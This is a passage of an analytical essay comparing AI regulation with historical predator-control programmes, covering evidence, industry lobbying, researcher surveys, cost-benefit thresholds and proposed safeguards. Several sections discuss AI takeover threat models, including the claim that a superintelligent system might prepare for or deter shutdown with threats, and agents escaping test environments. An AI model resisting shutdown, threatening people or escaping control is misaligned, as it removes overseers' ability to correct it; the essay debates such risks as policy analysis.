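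Legislatures also set bounties before anyone had counted dead sheep. Most AI law so far differs, because it imposes duties, such as incident reporting, that produce evidence. Some proposals would go much further without waiting for evidence. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "we cannot afford to wait for more evidence that the risk is imminent". He suggested getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them if no cheaper measure would work. AI companies also act before measuring when they release a model to millions of people without knowing its effects.

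The Biological Survey's budget came to depend on killing coyotes, and its own staff judged whether the killing worked. The nearest AI equivalents are the British and American safety institutes. New Humanist predicts that they will grow, and reports complaints that they don't explain why they focus on some risks and not others. The comparison is weak so far because the institutes only give advice. Companies whose income depends on releasing models have a much larger stake in the outcome, and some pay the evaluators who test them.

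Both sides of the AI debate use vivid cases in place of rates, as people did in the debate over predators. Dead eagles helped to end predator poisoning in 1972, although a different poison had killed them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes recent malicious acts by AI agents as resembling the rogue AI that some people fear, but it also reports that experts do not think today's systems could cause humanity to lose control. Optimists cite a cure for cancer that AI has not yet found, which is no better evidence of a rate than a disaster it has not yet caused.

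### Where the comparison breaks down

The harm wolves did was limited. Even in the worst five years on record in France, predatory wolves had about 52 known victims a year. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that software, unlike a human brain, can be copied perfectly at no cost by anyone with the hardware. A fault in one AI system can therefore appear in thousands of places at once. AI is also becoming more capable, so the harm it has done so far is a poor guide to what it could do later.

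Skeptics reply that copies still need chips, electricity and people to maintain them. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that AI could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran themselves. They expect that to take a long time and see each step toward it as a checkpoint where people could intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers that a superintelligent system might prepare for a shutdown attempt, or deter one with threats. The checkpoints are therefore useful only if people act on them early. Copying does have one safety advantage, because a developer that fixes a model on its own servers fixes it for every user at once. But the developer cannot recall a model that it has published for anyone to download.

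Industry's position is also reversed. Ranchers lost money to wolves and lobbied to have them killed, while AI companies profit from the supposed threat, so one would normally expect them to understate its harm. Skeptics answer that alarm can be good for business, because a product powerful enough to end the world sounds like a good investment. Companies can warn about a distant superintelligence while fighting rules on today's models, so their lobbying is better evidence of their interests than their statements. New Humanist cites an investigation by two campaign groups which found that industry pressure had weakened the EU's code of practice. It also reports that lobbying by companies including OpenAI helped defeat California's SB 1047.

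In 1930, 148 scientists signed a petition against the poisoning program. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Krueger says he initiated the statement. But signatories may not be typical of their field. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from 4,260 researchers in *What are AI researchers worried about?* Asked for their single biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. The survey also found that 87% thought AI's benefits equaled or outweighed its risks.

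That result is weaker than it looks. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The survey took place in mid-2024, before agents were widely used, and about 4% of those invited responded. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The surveys suggest that concern is common among researchers but seldom their main worry. In any case, counting signatures cannot replace measurement. The scientists of 1930 were right that the Survey lacked good data, but they could not prove their own claims about mice.

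Finally, a legislature can repeal a rule on companies, such as a reporting duty, whereas extermination is permanent, as it was for Tasmania's thylacine. The closest AI equivalent is Krueger's proposal to remove advanced chips and their factories, though engineers could rebuild them at great expense. New Humanist gives the skeptic's answer, "Panics fade, but laws linger." A worldwide system for monitoring computing power, for example, could outlast the fear that produced it. Governments do not always repeal the measures they can, and the predator program that Congress authorized in 1931 still exists.

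### People in the place of the wolves

The predator record also supports a much more alarming reading, in which people should fear ending up in the wolves' position. Krueger argues in *Facing ai extinction* that humans drove many species extinct by using their cognitive abilities to outcompete them for resources, and that AI systems could likewise deprive people of the resources they need. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets this out in three steps: humans dominate other animals mainly because they are more cognitively capable; if something more capable appears, humans will lose control of the future; and AI will be more capable. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the argument useful but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

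The first step, from greater intelligence to dominance, is open to doubt. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not dominate them. Another objection is that people dominate because of communication and stored knowledge rather than individual intelligence. The history of wolves fits this second objection well. A Montana wolfer did not need to be clever, because other people had made the strychnine and built the market for pelts. But this objection offers little comfort about AI, since AI systems can share what they learn even more easily than people can.

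Richards and colleagues add that less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species. They argue that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these today because people supply everything it needs. But the Devonian example also supports Krueger's argument, because it shows that a mass extinction requires neither intelligence nor hostility. Thylacines, similarly, were shot but also lost land and prey to sheep farming. AI's dependence on people may not last either, since companies, according to Krueger, are explicitly trying to build systems that can do everything humans do, including physical work.

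Two other parts of the record complicate his argument. Coyotes survived a campaign that killed more than a million of them, so a less capable species does not always lose. Wolves returned to the American West because enough people came to value them. If people were in the wolves' place, their survival might depend on what AI systems valued. But unlike wolves, which had no part in designing humans, developers train AI systems and can test them before release. Krueger replies that developers can instill values only approximately, and that tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot prove that it is safe.

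He also describes how people might give up control voluntarily. He thinks many would deploy a system that had a 99% chance of making them enormously rich and a 1% chance of escaping and killing everyone. That is plausible, because the person deploying it would receive most of the gain and bear only a tiny share of the loss. The argument from extinctions is a good reason to investigate loss of control, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that loss is.

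### When can a risk be ignored?

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price answers people who dismiss AI catastrophe as speculation. He argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Dismissing a real extinction risk would do far more harm than studying one that proved unfounded, so Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it.

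Price takes the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, roughly one in ten million, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species. But that is a rate per flight, and he does not say whether the AI equivalent of a flight is one model, one year or the whole technology. Airlines also know their accident rate because they have flown so many times.

Don Howard's *Apocalyptomania*, a reply to a 2017 speech by Elon Musk, objects to any argument from apocalypse. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it above zero outweighs every possible benefit. Every innovation might conceivably lead to some unimagined disaster, so the argument would forbid them all. Howard's claim that nobody was trying to build general AI is now out of date, but his point about infinite loss doesn't depend on it.

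Treating the loss as finite avoids the problem. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which concerns fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, multiplies a value of $5 million per life by the world's population. With 8 billion people, that comes to $40 quadrillion. If the chance of disaster were one in a trillion, the expected loss would be $40,000, which the benefits of a useful experiment could easily outweigh.

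Howard's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that nobody has data on events that have never happened, so analysts can pick whatever probabilities produce the answer they want. He concludes that cost-benefit arguments about rare disasters are always bad. That goes too far, because governments have to decide anyway, and any decision implies a guess about the probability, even if nobody writes it down. Price's rule needs only rough numbers, since people use it to choose which risks to investigate, not how much to spend on them.

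### An invented rule at three probabilities

Suppose a government requires developers to pay for outside tests before releasing their most capable models, and to fix any serious faults. Testing and paperwork cost $3 billion a year (C), and delays to useful products cost another $7 billion (S). The rule removes a tenth (e = 0.1) of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill a million people.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, a standard figure for US agencies. The catastrophe would therefore cost $10 trillion, and H is that amount multiplied by the catastrophe's annual probability.

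| Chance per year | Expected harm (H) | Harm prevented (e × H) | Cost and side-harm (C + S) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $200 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | Passes |
| 0.5% | $50 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | Fails |
| 0.05% | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | Fails |

The decision changes at a risk of 1% a year, where the rule prevents exactly $10 billion of harm. If the rule removed only a twentieth of the risk, the decision would change at 2%.

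Whether the rule passes depends as much on the definition of catastrophe as on the probability. The expert panel's estimates reached 10% over five years for most risks, or about 2% a year, and at that probability the rule appears to pass. But the panel counted any financial loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, and $100 billion is a hundredth of the loss assumed here. If the likely catastrophe were that size, the rule would prevent only $200 million of harm a year and would fail badly.

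*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes McGinnis, a critic of AI regulation, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating for existential risk now because the benefits of AI are certain and the danger is disputed. But the decision also depends on how likely the harm is. A harm with a 2% chance of occurring each year justifies giving up $7 billion of fairly certain benefits, while the same harm with a 0.5% chance does not.

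Jones asked how much a country should spend on reducing extinction risk, counting only people already alive. With a 1% risk over about ten years, the best level of spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP a year. With a 0.1% risk it is zero, and his simplified formula puts the threshold at about 0.33%. When he varied the assumptions across 10 million simulations, the average was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of them the best level was zero. The results depend heavily on how well the spending works. Jones assumes that half the risk is removable and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that part. These figures are assumptions, and the Biological Survey never measured how well its own spending worked.

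### When harm grows or cannot be undone

If the yearly chance of catastrophe starts at 0.5% and rises by a quarter each year, the invented rule costs more than the expected harm it prevents in each of the first four years, and less from the fifth. Over ten years it prevents about $166 billion of expected harm at a cost of $100 billion, a net gain of $66 billion before discounting later years. Waiting until the fifth year would raise the net gain to about $77 billion, but only if the rule still worked as well. If the delay reduced the share of risk it removed from 10% to 9%, the net gain would be about $64 billion, and starting at once would be better.

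Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied a technology whose possible damage grows with its abilities and that some industries cannot stop using once they adopt it. They found that when the possible damage is large, faster improvement is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. This is because the damage it could do also grows faster, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large benefits still to come.

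Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the opposite can be true if people discover harms only by using a technology. In one case of his two-period model, the possible harm is four times the benefit and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If people can't learn about the harm, adoption is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 25%. If they learn from use and can stop, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39%. (This follows from Gans's payoff equation; the threshold formula printed in his draft has a minus sign instead of a plus.) If they can't stop, immediate full adoption is best only below about 15%.

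Using a technology reveals its harms only if someone measures them, so Gans's argument for moving quickly is strongest for AI products that companies monitor closely and can withdraw.

Extinction is the most extreme irreversible harm. If the catastrophe in the invented example killed all 8 billion people, the flip point would fall from 1% a year to about one in 800,000 a year. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is roughly one in 20,000 a year. That is about 40 times the flip point, so the rule would be justified even at their low estimate.

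At such stakes the cost hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether e is above zero. A large enough H can justify a measure that works, but it also makes a measure that backfires correspondingly worse. For example, a rule that drove development toward less careful companies or countries could make extinction more likely. Three teams of researchers with 25 years of records could not agree whether killing wolves raised or lowered livestock losses, and nobody has comparable records for AI rules.

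### Safeguards that would have corrected predator policy sooner

Independent investigators would probably have helped most. If Montana had sent people to check a random sample of the losses claimed in 1894, it would soon have found out how little its ranchers knew about them. Governments could check a sample of AI incident reports in the same way, since frauds and computer intrusions usually leave records. These checks would measure only harms that have already occurred, but investigating near misses, such as agents that escape a test environment, may show how a catastrophe could begin.

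Congress could also have required the Survey to compare losses on ranges with and without its hunters. Such comparisons are harder with AI because companies usually release a model everywhere at once. A regulator could still assign extra audits to products at random, or ask a company to introduce a safeguard for some users first, and then compare the rates of fraud or attempted hacking. This method fails for rare disasters because there are too few to compare, just as ten years of deaths from shark attacks were too few to show whether a cull worked.

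The Survey should not have judged its own results. An outside auditor with its own budget could have done the evaluation that Durward Allen failed to get funded in the 1950s. AI safety institutes and regulators could have such an auditor too. Qualified people would be hard to find, because many of those who understand the most advanced models best work for the companies that make them.

Bailey recommended wolf-proof fences in 1907, but the Survey chose to kill the wolves. If it had been required to try reversible measures first, it would have tested the fences. The equivalent for AI is to release a model to a small number of closely monitored users before releasing it to everyone else. A limited release works well for faults that appear in use, but not for an accident inside a laboratory before release.

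Automatic stopping points would have helped where officials ignored warnings. If the thylacine bounty had ended as soon as the number of kills collapsed, Tasmania might have considered protection much earlier. Expensive AI restrictions could likewise lapse unless legislators renewed them, but an expiry date is risky where the danger is growing or irreversible, because the protection could end just when people needed it. If-then commitments instead tighten the rules when testers find a dangerous ability. Either kind of trigger requires someone who can act in time. Wisconsin's hunters, for example, exceeded their share of the wolf quota partly because the state could not close the season immediately.

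As Wagner argued when he proposed insurance for sheep ranchers, paying for their losses would have reduced the pressure to kill predators. Taxpayers compensate ranchers because nobody makes wolves, but companies make AI systems and profit from them, so those companies should pay for the damage. The panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. Requiring developers to pay for the damage their systems do, or to insure against it, would give them and their insurers a reason to measure it. This could work for fraud and cyberattacks, but not for a disaster that killed a million people, because no company or insurer could pay $10 trillion in compensation.
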